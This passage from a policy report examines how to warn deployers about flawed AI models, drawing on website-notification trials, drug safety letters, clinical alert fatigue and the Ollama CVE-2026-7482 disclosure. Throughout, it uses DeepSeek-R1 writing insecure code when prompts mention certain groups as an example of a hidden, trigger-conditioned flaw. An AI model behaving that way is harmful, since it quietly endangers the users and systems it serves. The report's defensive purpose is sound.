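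Go-betweens are most useful when they can make the repair themselves. Zeng and colleagues studied sites that sent browsers an incomplete set of certificates. Cloudflare fixed all 30 affected sites on its network, and the hosting company Unified Layer fixed 47 of 59, but only a minority of the sites at Amazon and GoDaddy improved. Zeng and colleagues did not investigate why, but a company can correct all its customers' certificates at once only if it manages them, rather than just renting out servers.

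The same distinction applies to AI hosting. A company that only rents out computers with powerful chips may not know that a customer is running R1, and can only forward the warning.

Nine popular websites had the same flaw because they all used a script from one outside company. The company's repair removed the flaw from all nine on 8 February 2016, perhaps after one of the sites complained. The uploader of a popular fine-tuned AI model could likewise repair a flaw for many users at once.

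### Cutting off the connection

An internet provider can do more than forward a message. *Tell Me You Fixed It* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) studied a European provider with about two million home customers. Some customers had devices that attackers could use to flood other people's servers with traffic. The owners had little reason to care, since the attacks would hit someone else.

The provider quarantined some of these customers, blocking all but a few websites and showing them a page that explained the problem and how to fix it. Customers could leave quarantine by filling in a form and pressing a button, even if they had fixed nothing, but they lost this option after two quarantines in a month.

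The provider could quarantine only 100 customers at a time, so it emailed others instead. It took no action on customers who appeared in the scans on the wrong day of the week. This made the assignment to these three groups close to random, although the researchers had not arranged it.

| Treatment | Customers | Problem gone |
|---|---|---|
| Quarantine, with an email | 247 | 87% |
| Email only | 169 | 75% |
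| No notice | 1,000 | 53% |

The 53% fix rate for customers without a notice is too high. Nearly 30% of these customers had appeared in only one scan, perhaps because a visitor had briefly connected a laptop, and Çetin and colleagues counted them all as fixed. Excluding them lowers the rate to about a third. Hardly any of the notified customers had appeared in only one scan, so notices helped more than the table shows.

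The comparison between quarantine and email is more reliable, and the difference is only 12 points. Most of the benefit came from the provider emailing its own customers at addresses they had supplied. None of the other trials found email from a stranger nearly as effective, though they involved different flaws.

The quarantine worked even though customers could easily get out of it. Of the customers who were quarantined once, two-thirds released themselves, and 86% of these had fixed the problem. The interruption seems to have been enough to make them read the page. However, about 11% of the notified customers complained about the disruption, and 16% were unwilling to change how they used their devices.

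A company that hosts AI models could similarly block a customer's control panel until someone had read a warning about the flawed model and ticked a box. The model would stay up, so the customer's product would keep running.

### Finding recipients without a scan

In *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?*, Chen and van der Ham-de Vos (2025) review ten warning campaigns from 2014 to 2024 and advise researchers against mass email. In their own campaign, which warned operators of servers that control internet-connected devices, only 2.25% of the operators fixed the problem. They recommend working through the Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit that regularly scans the internet. Anyone who proves they own an internet address can sign up for its reports on that address.

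This is sensible advice, but the campaign they cite to support it had not yet measured how many operators acted. Voluntary sign-up also leaves most people out. Zeng and colleagues sent some of their notices through Google Search Console, a free service that tells website owners about problems with their sites. Recipients read about 60% of the messages, but only 4% to 11% of the affected sites had registered with the service. Registered owners were more likely to fix some of the flaws whether or not they received a notice. A subscription service for AI flaws would probably also attract careful deployers first.

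All of these trials started with a scan that listed the affected sites. An AI developer usually can't make such a list, because a scan could find a model server left open to the internet but not a model that runs inside a company's network or behind a clinic's chatbot.

The percentages therefore leave out the first step of a warning, which is identifying the recipient. Suppose a notice raises the share who fix a flaw by 11 points among the deployers who get one, as it did for the sites with exposed source code. If the developer can identify only one deployer in ten, the gain among all deployers is about 1 point. The German trial's gain of about 30 points would shrink to about 3.

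The developer also cannot scan again to see whether the warning worked. Researchers can check a website every day without asking its owner, but they would need a private deployer's cooperation to learn whether it had changed its prompts or replaced the model.

A developer could still run a trial on a model's declared derivatives on Hugging Face, because anyone can see when an uploader edits a model card or replaces the files. After finding a moderate flaw, it could notify the uploaders of half the derivatives, chosen at random, and wait a few weeks before telling the rest. With about 200 derivatives in each half, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 20% in the share whose uploaders add a warning or a fix. If the flaw could injure someone, the developer should notify everyone at once.

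## Drug safety letters and clinical alerts: warnings about products that stay in use

When a drug turns out to harm some of the people who take it, nobody can fix it with an update, as a website owner usually can with a security hole. The side effect comes from the drug itself, much as R1's insecure code comes from its weights. Unless the danger is extreme, the drug stays on sale because it still helps many patients, and the regulator asks doctors to use it differently. Much like AI deployers, doctors choose the product and know what they are using it for, and their patients depend on them to read the warning.

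Valproate, for example, can cause birth defects if a woman takes it during pregnancy, but some patients do badly on the alternatives. In 2014 the European Medicines Agency recommended that doctors inform women better and start them on the drug only if other options had failed. According to *Impact of medicines regulatory risk communications in the UK on prescribing* (Weatherburn, Guthrie and colleagues, 2020), the agency reviewed the drug again four years later because of concerns that these measures had not worked well enough.

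Drug regulators have two advantages over an AI developer. Doctors need a licence, so regulators have a list of people to write to, and pharmacies and insurers record prescriptions, so researchers can measure how prescribing changes after a warning. Drug warnings are therefore good evidence on whether people act on a warning, but they are little help in working out how to find the people to warn.

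### How regulators warn doctors

Many side effects become known only after a drug is on the market. *Influence of drug safety advisories on drug utilisation* (Morrow, Mintzes and colleagues, 2022) reports that one study found later safety problems with 32% of the drugs approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

The most direct warning is a letter or email to individual doctors and pharmacists. The manufacturer or the regulator sends it to tell them to take certain actions or change how they use the drug, as the Irish study *How direct healthcare professional communications are operationalised* (2026) explains. Regulators also post alerts on their websites and publish bulletins that cover several drugs. In the United States, the FDA can require a "black box" warning, a prominent notice in the drug's official prescribing information.

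For the most dangerous drugs that remain on sale, the FDA can also make the manufacturer enrol patients in a registry, or allow only certified doctors and pharmacists to handle the drug. *Patient and Caregiver Experiences* reports that 51 drugs or drug classes had such restrictions in January 2021, and that little is known about whether they make treatment safer. An AI developer could impose similar restrictions only before it releases the weights, or on later downloads from a gated page.

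### What doctors changed

Dusetzina, Higashi and colleagues published the best-known review of FDA warnings in 2012. It covered 49 studies of 16 drugs or drug classes, and a third of the studies were about antidepressants. The results depended on what the warning asked doctors to do, according to *Many Federal drug risk alerts fail to achieve the recommended changes*, a summary from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, and Dusetzina (2011), in *Impact of FDA Risk Communications on Health Care Utilization and Health Behaviors*:

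- When warnings asked for extra tests, such as checking the blood sugar of patients on antipsychotic drugs, doctors did little more testing, or did it only for a while.
- When warnings told doctors not to prescribe two drugs together, they mostly stopped, but often only months or years later and after repeated warnings.
- When warnings advised against a drug for one group of patients, use in that group often fell a lot. It also fell somewhat among patients who were not at risk.
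- When warnings only urged general caution, the response varied widely.

Doctors were also more likely to avoid starting new patients on a drug than to take existing patients off it. A warning about an AI model would probably work the same way, since a company still choosing a model can pick another one more easily than a company that has built a product on it. A warning on the model's page can therefore be useful even though few existing deployers return to the page, because new ones have to visit it or a copy of it.

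Weatherburn and colleagues found 40 studies of 25 warnings in the United Kingdom and reanalysed the data where they could. They projected the prescribing trend from before each warning and compared it with what doctors prescribed 12 months later. Prescribing fell by 78% on average when a drug was withdrawn, by 34% when the regulator restricted or changed its approved uses, and by 11% when the warning only asked doctors to be aware of a risk. It fell by 47% after letters to individual doctors, compared with 13% after bulletins. For restrictions alone, it fell by 42% after letters and 17% after bulletins.

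These averages probably overstate the effect of an ordinary warning. Of the 40 studies, 26 were about four kinds of drug, including antidepressants and the contraceptive pill, and researchers may prefer to study and publish dramatic cases. Bad news about a drug also tends to come out before the official warning. In Canada, for example, prescriptions for the diabetes drug rosiglitazone fell substantially between May and October 2007, before the official warning in November. *Rosiglitazone use and associated adverse event rates in Canada* could not determine whether the warning had a separate effect.

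A simple before-and-after comparison would credit a warning with the whole fall in a drug's use, even if use was already falling. This may explain why, in the review *Impact of Safety-Related Regulatory Action on Clinical Practice*, 72% of such comparisons found that warnings had the intended effect, but only 41% of analyses that accounted for earlier trends found the same.

Morrow and colleagues avoided some of these problems by choosing the warnings by fixed rules before looking up the prescriptions. The 24 warnings came from Canada, Denmark, the UK and the United States and covered 19 classes of drug. They compared prescriptions with those in a country that had not issued the warning or, if no such country was suitable, with those in an earlier period. After the 20 warnings that did not concern the dose, prescriptions fell by an average of 5.8%, with an uncertainty range of 0.7% to 10.9%.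 They fell by more than 10% after only five of these warnings. Before the adjustment for the comparison group, the median fall was just under 3%.

Letters also did no better than website alerts in these data. The simple average of the unadjusted changes was a fall of 5.5% for the seven letters and 6.6% for the 13 website alerts. The two groups covered different drugs, so this doesn't show that letters are useless. But British letters may have looked so effective partly because regulators used them for the most serious dangers, much as American recall alerts often concerned expensive products.

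The number of prescriptions is also a poor measure of whether some warnings worked. Five of the 20 only told doctors what to do if a patient developed the side effect, and a doctor could follow that advice without prescribing the drug any less.

### Pioglitazone and zolpidem

On 15 June 2011, the FDA posted an alert on its website about bladder cancer and pioglitazone, another diabetes drug. Morrow and colleagues fitted a trend to American insurance claims from the previous 24 months and extended it over the 11 months after June. Prescriptions were 29.2% below the trend, a difference of 107.7 a month per 100,000 people. These figures imply that the trend predicted about 369 prescriptions a month per 100,000 people and that the actual number was about 261.

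This was the largest fall of the 24, but about seven in ten of the expected prescriptions were still filled. Some doctors may have missed the alert, and others may have decided the drug was still the best choice for a patient with a low risk of bladder cancer, but it is impossible to tell these cases apart from the claims data.

The FDA's January 2013 alert about the sleeping pill zolpidem shows that people can follow advice without reducing the total risk. Doctors moved towards weaker tablets, as the alert recommended, but the average quantity dispensed rose, and the total amount of the drug ended up 19.5% above the trend. Counting only the doctors who switched would have made the alert look successful.

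Specific instructions seem to help. In Morrow and colleagues' data, prescriptions fell by 11.1% after the five warnings with advice that most prescribers could use at once, compared with 4.0% after the other 15, though a difference that large could easily be due to chance. In *Differential Impact of Two Risk Communications on Antipsychotic Prescribing* (2013), Guthrie and colleagues studied two warnings about antipsychotic drugs for people with dementia in Scotland. They found much stronger evidence that the 2004 warning had worked than that the 2009 one had, and thought this fitted the differences in how the regulator had written and distributed them. The British finding that restrictions had a larger effect than "be aware" messages also supports specific advice, although regulators probably restrict drugs when the danger is greater.

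A notice that R1 "may produce insecure code in some contexts" would be a "be aware" message, whereas telling deployers to remove customers' names and locations from prompts gives them a step they can take the same day.

### Effects on patients the warning did not concern

Warnings often affect patients or drugs they were not about. After British warnings against certain antidepressants for children and teenagers, doctors also prescribed less fluoxetine, which the warnings did not target. The review of safety-related regulatory action included 22 articles that studied unintended effects of warnings about this class of antidepressants, and 19 of them found such effects.

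Patients who stop taking one drug often start another. In the UK studies, prescriptions for substitutes rose by an average of 28%. The health problems that the warnings were meant to prevent fell by 10%, while unintended ones rose by 7%. These were abortions after a warning about the pill, self-harm after the antidepressant warnings, and stomach or bowel bleeding after a warning about painkillers. The 10% and 7% figures cover different conditions, and only a few studies measured either, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give the net effect. But they show that a large change in prescribing may bring a much smaller improvement in health.

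Stopping a drug is sometimes more dangerous than taking it. *Varenicline and Nicotine Replacement Use* examined FDA warnings about varenicline, which helps people stop smoking. Prescribing fell in the US veterans' health system, and the study concluded that this may have harmed public health. It could not separate the effect of the FDA's warnings from that of the health system's own.

A warning about an AI model could have similar side effects. A software firm that hears about R1's trigger words might turn away Tibetan customers, or it might replace R1 with a model that nobody has tested for this flaw. A hospital might switch off a useful note-taking tool because of a flaw that affects only the code the model writes. The notice should therefore state which uses the flaw is not known to affect, and whether anyone has tested the obvious replacements.

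### Alerts at the moment of prescribing

A doctor who reads a safety letter in March may not see a patient it applies to until June. Prescribing software can give the warning when the doctor enters an order. It compares the order with the patient's other drugs, allergies and test results and displays an alert if it finds a problem. The doctor can then change the order or override the alert.

Computerised alerts often improve prescribing. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, found a benefit in eight of 13 randomised trials and 50 of 56 studies with weaker designs. Only three of the trials reported what happened to patients, so it is less clear how much harm the alerts prevented.

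Doctors nevertheless override most of these alerts. In an influential review, van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006) found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of most kinds of safety alert. The figure has hardly improved since. In *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) combined studies of alerts about drug-drug interactions and found an average override rate of 79.8%. The lowest rate in any study was 55.4%.

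### Fatigue or justified dismissal

Doctors frequently have a good reason to override an alert, so a high override rate does not prove alert fatigue, though it is often read that way. They may already plan to monitor the patient, or know that the allergy in the record is a mistake. In one study that van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed, experts agreed with 95.6% of doctors' overrides of valid alerts. Across the 23 studies in Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, the share of overrides that reviewers judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%.

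Many alerts are irrelevant. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* checked 382 alerts against patients' medical records and found that only 28 mattered clinically. The study used drugs chosen because doctors often overrode their alerts, so the share would be higher among alerts in general. Still, a doctor who dismissed all 382 would have been right more than nine times out of ten. Doctors may then dismiss alerts out of habit, including the ones that matter.

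In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) found that only one of 22 systematic reviews had defined alert fatigue in a measurable way. They suggest comparing override rates across different kinds of alert. If doctors override every kind at about the same rate, they have probably stopped reading the alerts. If the rates differ, doctors are distinguishing between kinds of alert, although they may still misjudge which are important. To measure fatigue directly, Ray and colleagues recommend looking for a lasting fall in the rate of appropriate responses.

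One set of alerts shows how much relevance matters. They warned doctors who were about to prescribe common anti-inflammatory painkillers to patients with a gene variant that slows the breakdown of some of these drugs. Doctors accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts, or 63%, according to *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*. The yearly rate stayed between 60% and 66% from 2020 to 2024, with no sign that doctors were tiring of the alerts.

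Doctors accepted 40% of the alerts for patients who had taken such painkillers before, and 96% of the rest (912 of 949, calculated from the published counts). They evidently reasoned that a patient who had tolerated the drug would continue to do so. That is often sensible, though a risk such as internal bleeding can remain even if nothing has gone wrong so far.

AI deployers are likely to reason the same way about a model that has worked well for a year. This would be a mistake for R1, because insecure code can run for a long time before anyone attacks it. A notice about a hidden flaw should explain why a deployer would not have noticed it, and should give the test to run near the top.

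### Does workload or repetition cause fatigue?

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested two explanations for alert fatigue. One is that clinicians have too much information to process and can't pick out the useful alerts. The other is that they get used to an alert and respond to it less over time.

The study followed 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at a network of health centres in and around New York City from January 2010 to June 2013. They received about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. The median clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and none of the drug alerts. Because almost nobody accepted the drug alerts, the clearest results are for the reminders.

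Clinicians' acceptance rate for reminders was 30% lower for each additional reminder they received per visit. It was also 10% lower for every 5-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient in the same year. About a quarter of reminders were such repeats. Clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept a reminder.

A 30% drop in the acceptance rate is large enough that an extra reminder could slightly reduce the total recommended care a clinician provides. Suppose a clinician gets three reminders per visit and accepts 20% of them, or 0.60 per visit. With a fourth reminder, the acceptance rate would fall to 14%, and the clinician would accept 0.56 per visit. This holds only if the additional reminders cause the drop, which an observational study cannot prove. Clinicians with more complicated patients also get more reminders, although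 Ancker and colleagues tried to adjust for this.

They found little support for the second explanation. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one of six new reminders. That reminder was for flu vaccination, and many patients had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. Six reminders is a small sample, though, and an earlier study found that doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% in 36 weeks.

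Repeated reminders to clinicians did harm, but Dusetzina found that repeated FDA warnings worked better, and a first reminder helped in the website trials. The results probably differ because of what recipients did with the first message. Many doctors and website owners never read it, so a second one gave them another chance. A clinician who has overridden a reminder has already responded to it. Clinicians who had overridden a reminder had an 88% chance of overriding it again for the same patient, compared with 52% for those who had accepted it the first time.

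The sender of an AI warning should therefore stop writing to deployers who have replied that they are unaffected or have fixed the flaw, unless the facts change. The sender can remind those who have not replied.

### Fewer alerts and severity tiers

Switching off irrelevant alerts is worth doing because it spares people useless messages, but its effect on their attention is easy to overstate. Ancker and colleagues mention a hospital where pharmacists overrode 93% of alerts before the hospital retired the irrelevant ones and 86% afterwards, so the share they heeded doubled from 7% to 14%. This could happen without anyone paying more attention. If pharmacists heed 70 of 1,000 alerts and the hospital switches off 500 that everyone overrides, they still heed 70, which is now 14% of the total.

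There is better evidence that people are less likely to remember a message when they receive more of them. In a randomised trial of public health messages by email, fax and text, the odds that a recipient remembered a message's content fell by 41% for each additional message per week. If half of the recipients remembered a message when they got one a week, about 37% would remember it when they got two. An AI developer that sends weekly notices about minor flaws may therefore make its customers less likely to remember a notice about a serious one.

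Hospitals also try to protect important alerts by sorting them into severity tiers. Van der Sijs and colleagues report the override rates from a study published in 2000:

| Type of alert | Serious | Less serious |
|---|---|---|
| Drug unsuitable for the patient's condition | 73% | 85% |
| Interaction between drugs | 85% | 93% |
| Overdose | 27% | 53% |

Doctors paid more attention to the serious alerts in every row, but they still overrode 85% of the serious interaction alerts. The type of alert mattered more than its level, probably because a doctor can correct an overdose by lowering the dose, while avoiding an interaction may mean finding another treatment. In another study, doctors overrode 89% of the high-level alerts, 96% of the medium ones and 85% of the low ones, so the labels made little difference.

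Putting "high severity" in the subject line is therefore unlikely to be enough. Van der Sijs and colleagues recommend that the program make alerts about potentially fatal mistakes hard to override, and either send minor alerts to a pharmacist or show them without interrupting the doctor. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) reports that studies at single sites have found tiered alert systems feasible, but this does not show that they protect patients in general.

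Interrupting people also has risks. One of the 13 randomised trials of prescribing alerts was stopped early because of unintended consequences. Badly timed interruptions also achieve little. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), clinicians described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared as soon as they opened a patient's record, when they had come to do something else. Similarly, a programmer would be more receptive to a warning while choosing a model or preparing an update than while restarting a broken service.

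For AI models, three tiers of warning would probably be enough. If a model recommends dangerous doses of medicine, the developer should phone the largest deployers and ask hosting companies to make customers acknowledge the warning. The developer should email deployers about a flaw like R1's, but not interrupt those who don't use the model to write code. A reminder that Gemma sometimes invents facts can stay on the model card.

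The right tier also depends on how the deployer uses the model, which the developer usually doesn't know. The subject line should therefore help deployers judge which tier applies to them. For example, "DeepSeek-R1: check code written for Tibetan, Uyghur or Falun Gong customers" would be more useful than "Important security notice".

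## Software security alerts: too many warnings, and what makes them work

Prescribing software can warn a doctor at the right moment because it has a list of the patient's drugs. Software developers keep a similar list of the packages of other people's code that each project uses, and a tool can compare it with a public catalogue of flaws. The sender of a warning doesn't need to know who runs the project, so this method avoids what looks like the weakest step in warning users of AI models, which is identifying them. The main problem is the number of alerts. Developers were already leaving many unanswered before 2026, when the number of newly published flaws doubled.

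### From a flaw to an alert

Ollama is a free program for running open-weight models on one's own computer or server. Until late February 2026 it had a flaw that could let a stranger read data from a server's memory, including users' conversations and the access keys of other services. There are five steps between such a flaw and a repaired product:

1. An organisation in the CVE programme gives the flaw an identifier, in this case CVE-2026-7482.
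2. The organisation publishes a record that software can read. The copy at GCVE (2026), a public vulnerability database, lists every Ollama version below 0.17.1 as affected.
3. A tool compares the record with a project's component list. If a company's chatbot uses Ollama 0.16.0, the tool finds a match.
4. The tool alerts the developers or prepares the update for them. Dependabot, a tool on the code-sharing site GitHub, opens a "pull request", which is a proposed change to the project's files.
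5. A developer checks that the chatbot still works, accepts ("merges") the pull request and installs the new version on the company's servers.

The list of affected versions has to be exact. The developers of curl, a data-transfer program that many other products contain, publish a file that names each affected release, more than 30 for a single flaw. The component list also has to be complete. If an engineer installed Ollama by hand on a spare server, it may not be on any list, in which case no tool will send an alert.

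Some tools work only if developers install them and look at the results. Others are services on sites like GitHub that propose updates automatically, as *Putting the Semantics into Semantic Versioning* (2020) explains. These services suit busy developers better, but they send more messages that developers didn't ask for.

### How developers respond

Mirhosseini and Parnin published an early study of automatic updates in 2017. Projects with automated pull requests updated their components 1.6 times as often as projects without a notification tool, according to *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026). Developers merged only about a third of the pull requests. In a survey, they worried mainly that an update might break something, that its effects were hard to understand, and that adapting their own code would take a lot of work.

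Suppose a project would make 10 updates a year on its own and makes 16 with the tool. If all 16 came from the tool's pull requests, and the project merged a third of those it received, the tool sent 48, or eight for each of the six additional updates. The tool's benefit may be smaller than this, because teams that install such a tool are probably more careful already. But an unmerged pull request doesn't always leave a project out of date, since a developer may have made the update by hand or stopped using the component.

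In 2021, Alfadel and colleagues found that Dependabot's security pull requests helped developers deal with known flaws, but that a significant portion stayed unmerged. That same year, Wessel and colleagues identified interruptions and noise as a central problem with automated helpers of this kind.

Fear of breaking something would discourage updates to an AI model more than updates to ordinary software. A programmer who updates an ordinary component can run the project's automated tests and often learn within minutes whether the project still works. A replacement model may answer thousands of questions slightly differently, and a small company is unlikely to have tests that would show whether the differences matter. An AI developer that offers corrected weights should therefore publish a comparison of the old and new models on common tasks, so that deployers need to do less testing of their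 own.

A tool that matches version numbers cannot tell whether a project uses the flawed part of a component. If the flaw is in how a package reads images, and the project uses the package only for text, the alert is correct but useless. *Reducing Alert Fatigue via AI-Assisted Negotiation* (2025), a position paper, reports that GitHub has added a function that dismisses likely false alarms. The paper proposes going further, with an AI assistant that passes on an alert only if the flaw applies to the project. The idea seems sensible, but the paper doesn't test it, and nobody seems to have measured whether developers fix more of the important flaws when a tool filters out the irrelevant ones.

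Dependabot's "cooldown" setting also reduces the volume by delaying updates and grouping them together. The delay does little harm if an update only adds features. It is riskier when a new version fixes a security flaw but its maker hasn't labelled it as a security update, because the tool delays it like any other update and the developer has no reason to install it sooner.

### Twice as many published flaws in 2026

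By the afternoon of 13 November 2026, the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVE identifiers published that year, according to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026). The tracking site CVE.ICU counted 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. Both 2026 counts exceed the 96,000 that experts had projected in September for the whole year.

Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the growth to people searching code with AI. VulnCheck credits Anthropic's bug-finding programme, Glasswing, with only 442 of the identifiers, so one company slowing down would not stop the increase.

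Attacks have also increased, but by less than the number of flaws. In October, researchers at Cisco Talos reported that published flaws had risen 105% in a year, while additions to the US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to use had risen 37% (Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*). These figures imply that the share of flaws reaching the list fell by about a third. VulnCheck, which keeps a broader list, finds however that the share has stayed at about 1.4%. Google counted 141 exploited flaws from January to August, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*). The three organisations evidently count different things, but all find that the number of exploited flaws is rising.

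Defenders also have less time. According to VulnCheck, the median time between a flaw's publication and its first use in an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. Part of this drop may reflect the larger number of new flaws for attackers to choose from.

NIST, which runs the US National Vulnerability Database, used to add details such as severity scores and lists of affected products to every CVE record. It did this for nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but NIST's Harold Booth told a conference on 15 April 2026 that "our ability to keep up is just not there" (Infosecurity Magazine, *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities*, 2026). Since that day, NIST has given priority to the flaws likely to have the widest impact and has put the old backlog into a category called "Not Scheduled" (NIST, 2026).

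A tool that relies on NIST's product lists may have nothing to match until NIST has analysed a flaw. NIST's record of the Ollama flaw was still awaiting analysis on 5 May. Echo, the company that assigned the flaw's identifier, had already supplied the affected versions, so other tools could use them. Any catalogue of flaws in AI models should require whoever submits a flaw to list the affected versions and file hashes, rather than expect a central staff to add them later.

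### October 2026

The strain on the people who handle warnings was especially clear in October, after AI tools found flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites. In *The humans burning out on AI's cyber frontlines* (Sabin, 2026), Samantha Lewis of the security company Armadin said customers had swamped her team with questions about whether they were exposed. The team spent days sorting through hundreds of supposed attack methods, many of which didn't work. At Palo Alto Networks, investigations that one consultant could once handle now needed five to 20 people.

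Early warnings about the PHP flaws also drew criticism because the predicted attacks were slow to come. By 27 October, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and outside researchers had confirmed successful attacks (Jones, 2026, *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws*). Anyone who had dismissed the first warnings as a false alarm then had very little time left. A sender can reduce this problem by separating what it has confirmed from what it expects. "We have confirmed the flaw but have not seen an attack" remains true if no attack comes, and the sender can send an update if one does.

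Acting on every warning is expensive and can cause new problems. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to fix the flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had found. It also suggests that hurried patching contributed to outages at Microsoft, Apple and other organisations in November. This is far from certain, because outages in the same week can have unrelated causes.

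### Choosing what to fix first

Many teams used to work through alerts in order of severity, a score from 0 to 10 for how much damage an attack could do. With twice as many alerts, sorting by severity no longer narrows the list enough. Microsoft's October release alone had 1,415 security advisories. Microsoft rated 85 of them critical, and attackers were known to be exploiting one of the flaws, according to Talos.

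On 10 June 2026, CISA (2026) ordered federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and put off the others. The urgency depends on four questions, which ExecutiveGov lists:

- Can people reach the affected system from the internet?
- Is the flaw on the list of those that attackers are known to use?
- Can an attacker automate the whole attack?
- How much control would the attacker gain?

In the worst case, an agency has three days to fix the flaw and must also check whether someone has already broken in, according to Cornelißen.

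CISA's assessment of the Ollama flaw, dated 4 May, covers three of the questions. CISA had no evidence of attacks, but judged that an attacker could automate one and that a successful attack would have a "total" technical impact. Only the operator can tell whether the software is reachable from the internet, which makes a large difference. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-7482*, Ollama's standard settings accept connections only from the same computer. The record gives the flaw a severity of 9.1, which counts as critical, but a statistical forecast on 10 May put the chance of an attack within 30 days at about 0.1%.

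A warning about an AI model could use questions in the same way. For DeepSeek-R1's insecure code, a deployer would need to answer whether it uses the model to write code and whether its prompts ever mention Tibet, Uyghurs or Falun Gong. If either answer is no, the deployer doesn't need to act on the warning. Deployers answer the questions themselves, so the developer doesn't need to know how each one uses the model.

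Any filter that sorts alerts by risk hides some important flaws. Suppose a team gets 1,000 alerts and attackers will eventually use 14 of the flaws, in line with VulnCheck's 1.4%. A filter that keeps nine in ten of those and discards nine in ten of the rest would leave about 111 alerts. The team could probably read them all, but it would miss one or two of the 14 flaws. If it read the first 111 unsorted alerts instead, it would find only one or two of them.

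Some open-source projects have also changed how they receive reports. In April, curl's lead developer, Stenberg (2026), described in *Daniel's week* a "high volume high quality flood" of security reports, produced mainly with AI. Since 26 October, people who find a low- or medium-severity flaw in curl have had to report it on the project's public page, where more people can help fix it. More than 90% of reports in recent years were below high severity, according to Cornelißen. But Stenberg says curl sends the details to the CVE database only when it releases the fixed version, which may be several weeks later. Until then, companies that rely on automatic alerts won't get one, even though anyone who watches the project can read about the flaw.

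### How Ollama's users found out

Ollama's users mostly run open-weight models, so they are nearly the same people an AI developer would need to warn. Ollama fixed the flaw quickly but took much longer to tell them about it.

Dor Attias of the security company Cyera reported the flaw to Ollama on 2 February 2026, according to the timeline in Indusface's *Bleeding Llama (CVE-2026-7482)*. Ollama had a fix by 25 February and asked Attias to apply for the CVE identifier himself. The next day, Attias warned the company that releasing the fix without labelling it as a security update would leave operators exposed. He applied to MITRE on 2 March and followed up on 26 March, but got no reply. In late April he asked Echo for an identifier, and it assigned one within two days.

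Echo published the CVE record on 4 May, according to the record itself (Indusface gives 1 May). Tools that rely on CVE records therefore had nothing to match for 68 days after the fix was public. Attackers may not have had to wait that long. Google's researchers think criminals may be using AI to compare old and new versions of a program and work out what a patch fixes. There is no sign that anyone did this with Ollama, but attackers can get a clue from an unlabelled fix even when operators see no reason to update.

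On 5 May, Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) estimated that about 300,000 Ollama servers were reachable from the internet. The default settings don't allow this, so someone must have changed them or used an installation that did. The newsletter threatroad, in *Bleeding Llama*, says this commonly happens when a tool meant for one person's computer becomes a shared service and nobody reconsiders its security.

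Cyera's figure counts exposed servers whether or not they were vulnerable, and some had presumably installed version 0.17.1 or later by then. Nobody seems to have published how many had, or how many updated after the warning. The figure also leaves out copies of Ollama on private networks, which a colleague or an intruder might still reach.

Because of the long delay, anyone with regular scans of these servers, including their version numbers, could estimate what the warning added. Updates between 25 February and early May would show how many operators update routinely. If the rate jumped after 4 May, the warning and the news coverage probably caused most of the increase. This would be the first good estimate of how people who run open-weight models respond to a security warning. It would be less reliable than the randomised trials with website operators, because other new Ollama versions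 came out in the same months.

The record is a good model for a notice. It lists the affected versions, the version to install, and measures for operators who can't update yet, such as keeping the server off the internet or requiring a login. It doesn't cover what may already have leaked. For operators whose server was reachable from outside, threatroad advises replacing its access keys as well, because a stolen key can still work after the update.

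The response to another set of flaws, in Ollama's Windows updater, was worse. According to the technology site Borecraft, Ollama had published no fix or advisory as of May 2026, and had stopped replying in January to Striga, which found the flaws. The only recommended protection was to turn off automatic updates, which are on by default. A Windows user who read both warnings would have been told to update Ollama and to turn off its updater. The user could do both by installing the new version by hand, but someone in a hurry could easily follow only one instruction.

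### A patched program with a flawed model

A company can install the latest version of Ollama and still be running a model that writes insecure code. Its alert tool would show no warning, because the tool checks the program, not the model's weights. The table compares the Ollama flaw with the one in R1.

| What the deployer needs | Flaw in Ollama | Flaw in R1's weights |
|---|---|---|
| A way to tell whether its copy is affected | Version number below 0.17.1 | File hash for an unchanged copy; a test for a derivative |
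| An identifier that tools can match | CVE-2026-7482 | None, since CVE identifiers don't cover model behaviour |
| A remedy | Install 0.17.1 or later | Change the prompts, review the code or use another model |
| Proof that the remedy worked | The new version number | Several hundred test answers |
| Follow-up on past harm | Replace access keys that may have leaked | Check code the model has already written |

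Ollama's users had every advantage listed in the middle column, but they still waited more than two months for an alert. A catalogue of model flaws would help only if someone were responsible for filing each flaw by a short deadline.

### Warnings when a model loads

Programs such as Ollama open a model's files each time they load it, which gives them a chance to check for known flaws. Such a check could work as follows:

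1. An independent organisation keeps a list of models with serious flaws. Each entry has the hashes of the affected files and a short notice.
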